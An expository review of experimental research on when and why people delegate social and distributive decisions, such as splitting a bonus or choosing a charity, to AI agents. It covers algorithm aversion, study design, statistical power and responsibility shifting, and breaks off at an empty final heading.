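# What drives people to hand social and distributive decisions over to AI agents

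## Delegation, algorithm aversion and decisions without a correct answer

Delegating a decision means letting another person or a machine make it and having that choice take effect. The delegate can now be an AI agent, an AI system that makes or carries out a decision on someone's behalf. Some of the decisions people delegate to these agents are social, meaning they concern how to share money, work or help among people whose interests conflict. In experiments by economists and psychologists, people's willingness to delegate such decisions depends a good deal on their relation to the decision.

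A manager has a $900 bonus to divide among three people who finished a project together. Anna had the idea, Ben put in most of the hours, and Carl got hold of the equipment. Chugunova and Luhan (2022) use a similar team in *Ruled by robots* to explain their experiment on redistribution. The manager can set the three amounts herself, or she can tell an AI agent to read the project records and send the amounts to payroll. She is the principal, the person who would make the decision if she did not delegate it. Anna, Ben and Carl are affected persons, who receive the result but do not decide it. Chugunova and Luhan point out that people in that position have no direct control over whether their employer uses an algorithm. A colleague in another department who hears of the split and complains that it is unfair is an observer, someone with no stake who judges, rewards, punishes or corrects an allocation.

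This manager earns nothing from any of the possible splits. A principal who does, such as a founder dividing a bonus pool that includes her own share, may have quite different reasons for wanting an agent to do it.

The manager has delegated only if the amounts the agent chooses are the ones paid out. If the agent suggests three amounts and she then sets them herself, she has taken advice. The delegation rate is the share of people who delegate when they can, or the share of delegable decisions that are delegated. If 40 of 100 managers with the option use it, the rate is 40 percent.

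### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The two best-known terms in this field come from studies of forecasting and estimation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the tendency to prefer a human to an algorithm even when the algorithm does at least as well. In five studies they varied whether people had seen a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both or neither, and then had them choose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. In the first study, participants predicted how real business-school students had ranked among their classmates, and earned $1 for each official forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for participants who relied on their own.

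People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of the participants who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83 percent saw the model do better. Even they tended to bet on it less often than people who had not seen its forecasts, although in one of the four studies that allow this comparison the difference was not statistically significant. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. The finding is therefore narrower than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests, because it concerns what people do after they see an algorithm err. As Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) later pointed out in *Algorithm appreciation*, participants in the groups that had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human.

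Algorithm appreciation, the term that Logg and her co-authors introduced, means giving more weight to an algorithm's judgement than to the same judgement from a human. Their design was to give everyone identical advice, tell some people that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and measure how far each person moved towards it:

weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

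In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then received the advice "163 pounds". Their average weight on advice, meaning the fraction of the way they moved toward it, was 0.45 when they thought the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would revise to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's. Participants also gave more weight to algorithmic advice when predicting the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). When asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, 119 researchers on average expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

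The two studies are compatible. Dietvorst and his co-authors mostly had people choose between a model's forecasts and their own, often after seeing the model's errors. Logg and her co-authors mostly compared one outside adviser with another and showed no errors, and they found that appreciation of the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. They also mostly measured how much people followed advice. The bonus choice in the earlier study is closer to delegation, because the chosen forecasts determined what people earned.

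### Why a split is different from a forecast

Once the outcome is known, people who disagree about other things can still agree on how far off a forecast was. Someone who wants a bonus for accuracy but rejects the forecaster with the smaller expected error is making a mistake. According to *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, some researchers speak of algorithm aversion only when the algorithm recognisably offers the better result. That condition is easy to apply to forecasts.

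Nobody can score the manager's division of the $900 like this. Suppose Anna worked 20 hours, Ben 60 and Carl 10. An agent that pays by the hour gives them $200, $600 and $100. Its error is zero if the target is pay by hours, but $300 if the target is an equal split, because Ben gets $300 too much. Someone who thinks there would have been no project without Anna's idea will reject both splits. An error can be computed only after someone chooses a target, and the three of them disagree about the target. Chugunova and Luhan say that redistribution in general has no objectively correct solution, since what is fair depends on the ideals of whoever is judging. A decision is value-laden when it trades off people's interests and has no answer that anyone can check against the facts.

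The reasoning behind algorithm aversion therefore does not apply to the bonus, because it depends on the algorithm doing "as well or better", and that phrase has no agreed meaning here. A manager who keeps the decision may think her team is owed a decision by someone they can argue with. Ben may not want software to weigh Anna's idea against his evenings. These are preferences about who decides, and they can be reasonable even if the agent would have chosen the same figures as the manager. Preferring an agent is no more correct than preferring a person, so an experimenter cannot treat a delegation rate, high or low, as a rate of error.

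This contrast has limits. Many allocations depend partly on forecasts. Whether Carl will resign over $100 is a question of fact, and an algorithm might answer it better than the manager does. A principal can also fix the standard in advance. If she has already decided to pay by hours, and the agent counts hours more accurately than she does, then refusing to use it on grounds of accuracy is a mistake by her own standard. And some splits are hard to defend on any view, such as one that gives the least to the person who contributed the most on every measure. The trade-off that remains once the facts and arithmetic are settled still has no checkable answer.

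### What researchers believed by about 2019

By the end of the 2010s, the usual expectation was that people would not want machines to make decisions of this kind. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019), the same researchers' short account of the work, covers six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. One experiment compared clicks on advertisements for advice from a human and from an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rates were close, at 1.8 percent for the human and 1.6 percent for the algorithm. For dating advice, they were 2.1 percent and 0.5 percent.

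Another of these experiments measured how much people relied on an algorithm's prediction of a stock index. Reliance was 0.41 on the researchers' measure when the task description said share prices depend on numerical indicators, and 0.22 when it said they depend on feelings and intuition. The gap nearly closed (0.40 against 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can compose music and understand emotions. Both results bear only indirectly on the $900 bonus. Castelo and colleagues changed how subjective the stock task seemed, but it still had a correct answer, and a person looking for dating advice is mostly considering their own interests.

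Bigman and Gray provided more direct evidence in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). They asked participants how permissible it was for a human or a machine to make decisions about life, death and liberty. They used "aversion" more loosely, to mean finding a machine's moral decisions less acceptable than a human's, whether or not the machine performs better. Each participant read about only one decider and rated it from 1 to 5.

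| Decision | Human decider | Machine decider |
|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People preferred the human even when the machine made the same choice with the same result, and in further studies even when that result was good. Bigman and Gray traced part of this preference to a belief that machines lack a full mind. They distinguished agency, the capacity to think and plan, from experience, the capacity to feel. In the parole study, participants rated a human committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20. Both differences statistically accounted for some of the drop in permissibility.

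That explanation is weaker for experience than these numbers suggest, because making a machine seem more capable of feeling did not reduce the aversion. Limiting the machine to advice and leaving the final decision to a human did reduce it, which suggests that much of the objection was to delegation itself. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) later proposed that people also object because they expect an algorithm to maximise some measured outcome and dislike settling moral trade-offs that way.

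Bigman and Gray's participants were also observers in nearly every respect. They were not deciding a parole case or seeking parole themselves. They lost nothing by disapproving of a machine, and nobody offered to relieve them of an unpleasant choice. Their ratings are good evidence of what onlookers find acceptable in extreme cases, but much poorer evidence of what a manager will do when a bonus is due.

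General reluctance towards AI has since turned out to be modest on average. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from two decades of consumer experiments. It found an average aversion of about 0.2 standard deviations, approaching zero in the most recent years, whereas the gap in the driving study above was 1.6. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes another synthesis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI when they think it more capable than a human and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no systematic preference for the human answers.

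Experiments with people in the other roles further complicate the 2019 findings. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found that principals facing a real moral choice delegated it more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, most of the affected people chose an algorithm to divide their earnings.

### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

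Experimenters often study such choices using two simple games with real consequences. In the dictator game, one person, the dictator, receives $10 and decides how much to give to a recipient. The recipient has no say and cannot retaliate, so a dictator who gives something away is acting out of concern for the recipient or for how keeping everything would look. In a variant closer to the manager's position, the person deciding divides the $10 between two other people.

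In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of the $10 and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Turning down an offer of $2 costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8, so a responder who cared only about money would never do it. Some responders might, however, so a generous offer can be in the proposer's own interest. Suppose a proposer believes that an offer of $2 has a 50 percent chance of acceptance and an offer of $4 has a 95 percent chance. Offering $2 would earn the proposer an average of 0.5 × $8 = $4.00, while offering $4 would earn 0.95 × $6 = $5.70. Even a wholly selfish proposer would therefore offer $4, though the same person might give nothing in the dictator game, where the other player has no veto.

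In the dictator and ultimatum games, an AI agent can choose the dictator's gift, make the proposer's offer or decide for the responder whether to accept it. Neither game has a right answer, but both produce a dollar amount, so experimenters can compare what people do themselves with what happens when they hand the choice over.

### What fixes the agent's choice

When an agent chooses the split, its value specification determines how it trades off one person's interests against another's. This includes the developer's written principles, the system's training and the user's instructions. A dictator who tells the agent to give the other person $3 has fixed the split, but one who types "split this fairly" leaves the agent to choose. The division it then chooses is its default allocation, which is an equal split if it sends $5 to each person.

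Instructions that look precise can leave just as much open. The manager might ask the agent to divide the $900 "according to contribution" without specifying how many hours of work an idea is worth. If the agent pays by the hour, perhaps because the project records list hours, it has made that decision for her, and Anna gets $100 less than she would under an equal split. A thousand managers dividing such bonuses by hand would weigh ideas against hours in many different ways. If they all give the same vague instruction to the same agent, it may weigh them the same way for most of their teams.

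## How to measure willingness to hand over a value-laden decision

Whether a manager would leave the $900 to an agent depends partly on how a researcher puts the question to her. The researcher has to decide who takes part, whether any money changes hands, what the alternative to the AI is, and what people know about it. Other choices are how far the AI can act alone, whether people can decline it, and what to record. Two careful studies of the same decision can differ on all of these and report delegation rates that are not comparable.

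### The participant's role

Only the principal, the person with authority over a decision, such as a manager, can delegate it. Researchers can also ask the people affected who they would prefer to make the decision, and ask observers what they think of the principal's choice. These answers may be useful, but they don't measure how often principals delegate.

Freisinger and Schneider (2021), in *Only a Coward hides behind AI?*, studied a layoff decision from the perspectives of both decision-makers and the people affected. Decision-makers were less willing to delegate the decision to an AI when acting on someone else's behalf than when acting on their own. The people affected did not generally prefer a human to an AI. Studying only one of these groups would have given a misleading picture of what people in general want.

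### Real or hypothetical stakes

Making a choice real can raise or lower the delegation rate. Hüholt and Szech compared a hypothetical charity decision with one that could trigger an actual donation. Delegation to an AI was higher in the real version (29.74 percent, against 25.92 percent in the hypothetical one), while delegation to another person was lower (15.93 percent against 20.67). The gap between the two rates was about 5 points with hypothetical stakes and 14 points with real ones. No single correction could turn the hypothetical rates into the real ones, because the rate for AI was too low and the rate for another person was too high.

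A study can use real stakes without spending much. Hüholt and Szech paid out the donation for one participant in ten, so each participant had to decide as if their choice might count.

### The alternative to the AI

If the manager's only other option is to set the amounts herself, she may choose the agent because she trusts it or because she would rather not decide. The delegation rate alone cannot separate these motives. It helps to offer a second group of managers a human delegate instead, since both groups should share the wish to avoid deciding. The difference between the groups reflects a preference between delegates, but it also depends on which human the researcher picks. Hüholt and Szech used another participant with no special expertise, and a professional mediator might have attracted more people.

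A lottery would be a stricter comparison, because nobody delegates to a random draw for its judgement. Suppose 30 of 100 managers let an AI agent choose the split, and 25 of another 100 let a random draw choose among several reasonable splits. Most of the delegation to the agent would then reflect a wish to avoid deciding, and only about 5 percentage points would reflect anything specific to the AI.

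Participants also have to believe what they are told about whether their adviser is an AI or a person. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others discussed it with nobody. The researchers told everyone that the study involved no deception. Everyone who chatted with the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64 percent of those who chatted with a person believed it was a person. The main results held when the researchers excluded those who didn't believe what they were told, but researchers who don't ask about this can't know whether participants in the human condition thought they were talking to a person.

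### What participants know about the AI

Hüholt and Szech didn't tell participants how their AI worked or how well it performed. They argue that such details tend to reassure people, and that their rates of delegation to AI are therefore a lower bound. That is plausible for details about competence, but in a value-laden decision, details about the agent's rule can just as easily put people off. A manager who learns that the agent pays strictly by the hour will be more willing to use it if she agrees with that rule, and less willing if she thinks the project succeeded because of Anna's idea. If she knows the rule exactly, delegating is little different from choosing the rule herself.

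Smaller details can also bias a comparison. In early scenarios in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), the AI had a name and the human executive did not. For a later study with 302 US residents, the researchers named the human "Everett" to rule out an effect of the name on the answers.

### Advising, drafting and acting

People may welcome an AI's opinion on a decision and still refuse to let it decide. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured how far willingness falls as the AI gets more control. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and used each person's answers to build three AI advisers for that person. Participants then read the advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between a close friend's 30th birthday party and preparing for an important presentation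 at work. A participant who ranked care for friends above personal success saw replies along these lines:

| What the adviser shares with the participant | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping commitments under pressure builds a reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself |

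Participants first chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar dilemma. They picked the one that shared only their reasons 40 percent of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31 percent, and the one that shared only their decision 29 percent.

Participants then considered six new tasks. Three were personal messages, such as an apology to a friend. The other three affected more people: splitting $1,000 among charitable causes, choosing which job candidates should advance, and removing posts from a forum. For each task, participants said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also chose whether to let an adviser draft replies to five friends, which they could edit before sending. Participants refused every adviser in 12 percent of choices about consulting, 27 percent about drafting and 38 percent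 about acting.

The rise of 26 percentage points from consulting to acting (95 percent confidence interval, 20 to 32) is the most reliable part of this result, because both questions concerned the same six tasks. The two questions appeared one above the other on the same screen, though, which may have led people to treat them differently. The drafting figure is harder to compare because the friends' messages described different situations.

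These percentages are shares of choices, so they don't show how much participants differed. Of the 121 participants, 28 (23 percent) refused to let any adviser act in any of the six tasks. The other 93 refused in about one choice in five. Participants refused nearly as often for the personal messages (37 percent) as for the tasks affecting others (40 percent), although three tasks of each kind are too few to tell whether that difference matters.

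Participants who let some adviser act for them divided their choices almost equally among the three, so the one that matched both their decisions and their reasons had no advantage. Part of the explanation may be that people can ignore advice, so an adviser that starts from their values and reaches the opposite conclusion is useful as a second opinion, but if it acts for them, they have to live with whatever it does. Participants also never saw how any adviser would handle the new tasks, and agreement about a birthday party is weak evidence of how an adviser would choose between job candidates.

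Park and colleagues suggest several other reasons, which their design could not separate. People may care about who is responsible for the outcome, whether they can review or correct what the AI does, and how used they are to AI doing that kind of task. A general profile may also miss the values that matter in a particular case. Participants with sharper priorities, meaning larger gaps between competing values in their questionnaires, were more likely to refuse drafts. The third with the sharpest priorities refused 41 percent of drafts, while the third with the weakest refused 16 percent. This is some evidence against the idea that an adviser built around someone's values will reassure the people who hold them most firmly.

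The experiment may understate the importance of shared reasons. When separate readers compared replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, they rated the reasons only 3.02 out of 5 for distinctness, so some participants may not have noticed which adviser reasoned as they did. The tasks were also hypothetical, so no participant had an adviser actually send the apology.

### Whether people can refuse

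The opening question in Park and colleagues' experiment offered only the three AI advisers, so on its own it would have suggested that all 121 people wanted an AI's advice. Participants could refuse all three only in the later questions, which included the answer "None of them", and some did.

Researchers can also test whether people will give something up to delegate. *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, by Tontrup and Sprigman, describes a dictator game in which participants could involve ChatGPT in dividing $10 only if they accepted a longer experiment. Those who accepted presumably valued ChatGPT's involvement more than the extra time.

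Researchers can measure willingness to delegate only when delegation is optional, but this makes the effects of delegation harder to measure. Suppose 30 of 100 managers choose to have an agent divide their team's bonuses, and those teams end up with more equal bonuses than the other 70. The agent may have caused this, or managers who would have split the money equally anyway may have been more likely to choose it. To separate the two explanations, the researcher has to assign managers to the agent at random, but then their use of it can't be a measure of willingness because they didn't choose it.

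### Choices, stated preferences and ratings

A researcher can record what people choose, what they say they would choose, or how they rate a decision-maker. These measures can give different results. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, most people affected by the decisions chose an algorithm to make them, yet people were less satisfied with the algorithm's decisions than with a human's.

In Maier and colleagues' study, too, ratings would have been a poor guide to behaviour. Participants rated the AI adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human one and 0.98 more rational, which are large differences. The average donation was £25.80 after a chat with the AI, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no adviser, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Part of the reason may be that the AI and human advisers, when they named an amount, suggested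 almost the same one (£36.70 and £35.90), so participants could trust the AI far more and still have no reason to donate differently.

Results also vary with the type of measure across the wider literature. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the synthesis of 163 studies that MIT Sloan summarised, found a stronger preference for AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour.

Stated preferences are still useful for comparing many tasks at once. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz et al., 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 uses of AI in nine areas of life, and each person evaluated one randomly chosen use from each area. For the main question, they rated how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

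| Area | Average answer (0–4) | Wanted AI to do the entire task |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor. With the other factors held constant, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with an answer 0.47 points higher. People also wanted to hand over more when they wanted the AI to take the lead in a human-AI team (0.20 per point), had already used AI for the task (0.16) or expected it to save them money (0.07 per point). They wanted to hand over less when they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling (−0.08 per point). Once the model included the other factors, neither privacy concerns nor the task's effect on the well-being of people the respondent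 cared about predicted the answers.

These are correlations, and the one with trust is less informative than it looks, because asking how far someone trusts an agent to complete a task is close to asking whether they would let it do the task. The respondents were also unusually comfortable with AI. 62 percent had a positive or very positive attitude to it, and more than half used language models at least daily.

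The survey is only loosely relevant to value-laden decisions because its categories mix them with routine tasks. The work category includes reviewing job applicants, which trades off people's interests, but also sorting receipts, and the communication category includes translation and booking appointments. On average, fewer than 60 people saw each task, so Wheeler and colleagues did not compare preferences task by task. Some respondents who wanted the AI to do most of a task also wanted to approve the result before anything happened, which leaves the decision with them. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy". Only 8.8 percent of the written answers explicitly asked for that kind of control, although the question did not prompt people to mention it.

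A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how close someone is to changing their mind. A manager who would use the agent if it saved her an hour and one who would never use it are both recorded as refusing. *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment registered for May 2026 with about 1,500 US adults, could distinguish such cases because it measures the smallest improvement in performance, equal treatment or cost that would make respondents accept an AI in roles such as judge. It also includes a donation task with real incentives.

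### How many people a comparison needs

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if too few people take part. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the size they expect (the power). For two separate groups with true delegation rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

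n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. In Hüholt and Szech's first study, 17 percent of participants delegated to an AI and 6.75 percent to another person. The sum in square brackets is 0.1411 + 0.0629 = 0.2040, and the squared difference is 0.1025² = 0.0105. The required sample is therefore 7.84 × 0.2040 ÷ 0.0105, or about 152 people per group, compared with about 400 per group in the study.

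Hüholt and Szech found that 29.74 percent of people delegated to an AI when the stakes were real and 25.92 percent when they were hypothetical. Detecting this difference takes about 2,150 people per group. The difference is little more than a third as large as in the previous example, which alone multiplies the required sample by seven. The rates are also closer to 50 percent, where individual choices vary more, and this roughly doubles the required sample again. Hüholt and Szech had around 1,200 people in each group. Their result was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but even if the true rates were exactly the ones they observed, a repeat of the same size would have only a slightly better than even chance of reaching significance.

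The same arithmetic applies to studies that report no difference. Hüholt and Szech also varied whether participants chose which donation to make or which to destroy. The rate of delegation to another person was 4.52 percent when they chose which to make and 8.96 percent when they chose which to destroy. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and Hüholt and Szech concluded that the framing has no effect. But only about 200 people who could delegate to a human saw each version, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 500 per version, so whether the framing affects delegation to humans is still an open question.

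A smaller study can easily miss a large difference. If 15 of 50 managers delegate to an agent and 13 of another 50 delegate to a person, the estimated difference is 4 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 14 points in favour of the person to 22 points in favour of the agent. Someone who reads only that the difference was "not significant" would not know that the study hadn't ruled out a large difference in either direction.

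Maier and colleagues handled this better by reporting Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without a difference. Their donation data were 5.2 times as likely if the AI and human advisers had equal effects as if their effects differed, which is moderate evidence of no difference. The figure was only 2.4 for the AI adviser compared with no adviser, which is weak evidence. These numbers depend on how large the researchers assume a difference would be if it existed.

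Studies that ask the same people both questions can use fewer participants, because they compare each person's own answers. Park and colleagues calculated from a pilot that they needed roughly 75 to 100 participants for their main comparison between advisers.

### A checklist for reading a delegation rate

- Did the participants have a decision to hand over, or were they affected persons or observers?
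- Did their choice have real consequences, and for whom?
- What would have happened if they had not chosen the AI, and did they believe it?
- What did they know about how the AI would weigh people's interests?
- Could the AI act without their approval?
- Could they refuse, and did either option cost them anything?
- Is the figure a share of people, a share of choices or an average rating?
- How many people were in each group, and how wide is the confidence interval around the difference?

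## Why people who must decide for others hand the decision to an AI

A manager who earns nothing from the $900 bonus pool may still want someone else to divide it, because if Carl gets the least, she has to explain it to him. Delegating to feel or appear less responsible for a result is called responsibility shifting. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which people delegated to other people.

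### Delegating to another person

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in groups of four. One student, the dictator, could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 points each to himself and a second player and 1 point each to the other two, the receivers. In some groups he could also leave the choice to the second player. In those groups, 17 percent of dictators delegated when the receivers had no way to respond, and 56 percent did when a receiver could pay to reduce the other players' earnings.

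Receivers punished dictators much less when a delegate chose the unequal split, taking an average of 1.31 points from them, compared with 4.27 when dictators chose it themselves. Bartling and Fischbacher explain this with a measure that holds a player responsible for a bad outcome to the extent that their move made it more likely. In the experiment, 17 percent of dictators chose the unequal split, 56 percent delegated, and 40 percent of the delegates then chose the unequal split. The probability of an unequal split before anyone moved was therefore 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40, or about 39 percent. Delegating raised it to 40 percent, and the delegate's choice raised it to 100, so by this measure the delegate is responsible for nearly all of the outcome. Receivers held the dictator a little more responsible than that, and about a quarter of the points they took from the two players came from the dictator.

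In another version, dictators could delegate only to a die, which had a 40 percent chance of choosing the unequal split. Because a die can't be responsible, the dictator keeps all the responsibility under the measure. Receivers also held the dictator mostly responsible, taking 2.98 points from one whose die came up unequal, compared with 4.64 from one who chose that split himself. Fewer dictators delegated to the die (39 percent) than to a person, but with about 35 dictators in each version, the difference was not statistically significant. An AI delegate might take the blame, as the second player can, or it might leave most of the blame with the person who delegates, as the die did.

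These dictators stood to gain 4 points from the unequal split, so they were not in the manager's position. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes 2016 experiments by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham that came closer to it. Participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or for their boss, and could let an office manager choose. They delegated more often when the room was for the boss, especially when the options were unappealing two-star hotels. Across several kinds of decision, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves.

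Fear of blame explains some of this, because participants delegated more when the boss would know who had made the booking. But even when the boss would never know, they delegated more than when choosing for themselves. Steffel concluded that the prospect of feeling responsible for someone else's bad outcome is enough to make people delegate. Participants also avoided delegating to co-workers below them, or to anyone if they would remain officially responsible.

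*Delegating Decisions* (Steffel and Williams, 2017) reports eight experiments in which people delegated difficult choices regardless of the delegate's expertise. In a pilot study, 196 people imagined ending up with an ice cream they disliked. On average, they rated their own responsibility 5.91 out of 7 if they had picked the flavour and 4.52 if they had left it to the server.

On this evidence, an AI should be a poor delegate for someone who wants to avoid responsibility, because it has no rank and cannot be held accountable, and any expertise it has should hardly matter.

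### One child or seven

Hüholt and Szech tested this by asking 5,639 participants to choose between two real charities. A $5 donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and a $7 donation would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Both protect young children from conditions that can kill them. The researchers paid for the donation, and the net was the default if a participant did nothing for 20 seconds. Participants could also delegate the choice, some to an AI and others to another participant. Those who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

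The choice involves values, but some facts also bear on it. Participants who explained their decision sometimes just compared seven children with one. Others argued that malaria kills more people, that nets last for years, or that one charity saves more lives per euro. Participants did not agree on an answer. In the first study, 56 percent of those who chose which donation to make picked the vitamins, compared with 35 percent in the US sample of the second study.

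| Study | Participants | Delegated to an AI | Delegated to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, mostly students in Karlsruhe | 800 | 17% | 6.75% |
| Study 2, representative German and US samples | about 4,840 | 27.8% | 18.3% |
| Repeat with a US sample | 592 | 18.6% | 11.0% |

In each study, more people delegated to the AI than to a human, and in the second study the gap did not differ detectably by country, age, gender or ethnicity. The second study also ruled out the explanation that people were reluctant to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech told a third group that the human delegate had already decided and would have nothing more to do. In this group, 11.6 percent delegated, compared with 11.0 percent of those offered a human delegate without this reassurance.

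The repeat study found a gap of 7.6 points, but with about 200 people per group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 15 points. The same authors ran it with the same materials, so an independent repeat would be more convincing.

The experiments show that an AI is a more popular delegate than a stranger, but most people in all three samples decided for themselves. The rate of delegation also varied between studies. When people chose a charity to receive a real donation, 29.7 percent of those who could delegate to the AI did so in the second study and 18.6 percent in the repeat, although the decision was the same.

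### Hard choices

People who found the donation choice difficult delegated it far more often. In the second study, counting both kinds of delegate, 16.8 percent of those who called the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41.0 percent of those who called it very difficult. In the first study, the rates were 9.8 and 23.7 percent.

This fits the idea that people delegate to escape a burden, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants rated the difficulty after deciding whether to delegate, and some may have called the choice hard because they had just handed it over. Difficulty may also have little to do with responsibility, since someone torn between nets and vitamins may just want to be finished with the question. In a large experiment, Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found that people were more willing to give up control over a choice when they were less sure what they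 would choose, apparently because doing so spared them from deciding.

The difficulty of the choice also cannot explain the AI's advantage because, as Hüholt and Szech point out, both delegates relieve people of making that choice and of learning how it turned out.

### What real stakes changed

Hüholt and Szech expected people to delegate more when the donation was real, because there would be more responsibility to escape. Delegation to the AI did rise, but delegation to a person fell.

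The paper summarises these opposite movements with an odds ratio of 0.60, which means the odds of delegating to AI were 40 percent lower when the decision was hypothetical. It incorrectly describes this as delegation being 40 percent less likely. The odds of delegating are the share who delegate divided by the share who don't, so a rate of 29.74 percent gives odds of 0.2974 ÷ 0.7026, or 0.42.

| Delegate | Odds, real donation | Odds, hypothetical donation | Hypothetical ÷ real |
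|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Person | 0.19 | 0.26 | 1.38 |

The reported 0.60 is an interaction term (0.83 ÷ 1.38) that compares the effect of hypothetical stakes on delegation to AI with their effect on delegation to a person. Delegation to AI was only 3.8 percentage points, or about 13 percent, lower in the hypothetical version. In percentage points, more than half of the interaction comes from the change in delegation to a person.

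So we need to explain why people avoid the human delegate at least as much as why they choose the AI. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people find it hard to justify handing a moral choice to a random stranger and feel that if a human is going to decide, it should be them. An AI is a different way of deciding, so handing the choice to it is easier to defend.

A simpler possibility is that a real donation gives people more reason to get the decision right. A randomly drawn participant is unlikely to be a better judge than they are, so more of them keep the choice. Those who think an AI would judge better have more reason to use it. This predicts both changes without assuming that anyone is avoiding responsibility.

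The two versions differed in more than their stakes. Participants in the hypothetical version knew they would not have to pick a charity even if they said they would decide for themselves, whereas those in the real version faced a countdown. But these differences were present whichever delegate participants could use, so they do not obviously explain why the rates moved in opposite directions.

### Do people feel less responsible after delegating to an AI?

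After the decision, participants rated how responsible they felt, how responsible they wanted to be and how far they had a moral duty to decide. The averages of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, follow from the regression that Hüholt and Szech report:

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |
| Person | 3.97 | 3.21 |

People who delegated reported feeling less responsible than people who didn't, and the difference was larger with the AI (1.00 against 0.76). Hüholt and Szech see this as a sign that an AI makes it easier to offload responsibility.

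The four averages give only weak support for that. People who delegated reported nearly the same level of responsibility whichever delegate they used. Most of the extra difference comes from those who kept the decision, who reported more responsibility when the alternative was an AI. This could be because people who felt less responsible to begin with were more likely to delegate when the delegate was an AI, leaving a more conscientious group on average.

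A fairer comparison includes everyone, whether or not they delegated, because the researchers assigned the delegates at random. Replacing a human delegate with an AI made almost no difference to how responsible people felt overall. The averages, weighted by delegation rates, were 3.85 for people who could use the AI and 3.83 for people who could use a person. Hüholt and Szech say they cannot tell whether delegating reduces responsibility or whether people who feel less of it are more likely to delegate.

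Other work on people's own sense of responsibility is mixed. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Dong and Bocian (2024) in which people attributed more responsibility to an AI for their own transgressions than for other people's, which looks like self-protection. They also cite Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), who found no significant difference in perceived responsibility between all-human teams and teams that included a machine. Fear of what others will think may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) found that delegating to a machine helps people avoid punishment. But in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), observers held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI.

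### Sincere trust or a convenient belief

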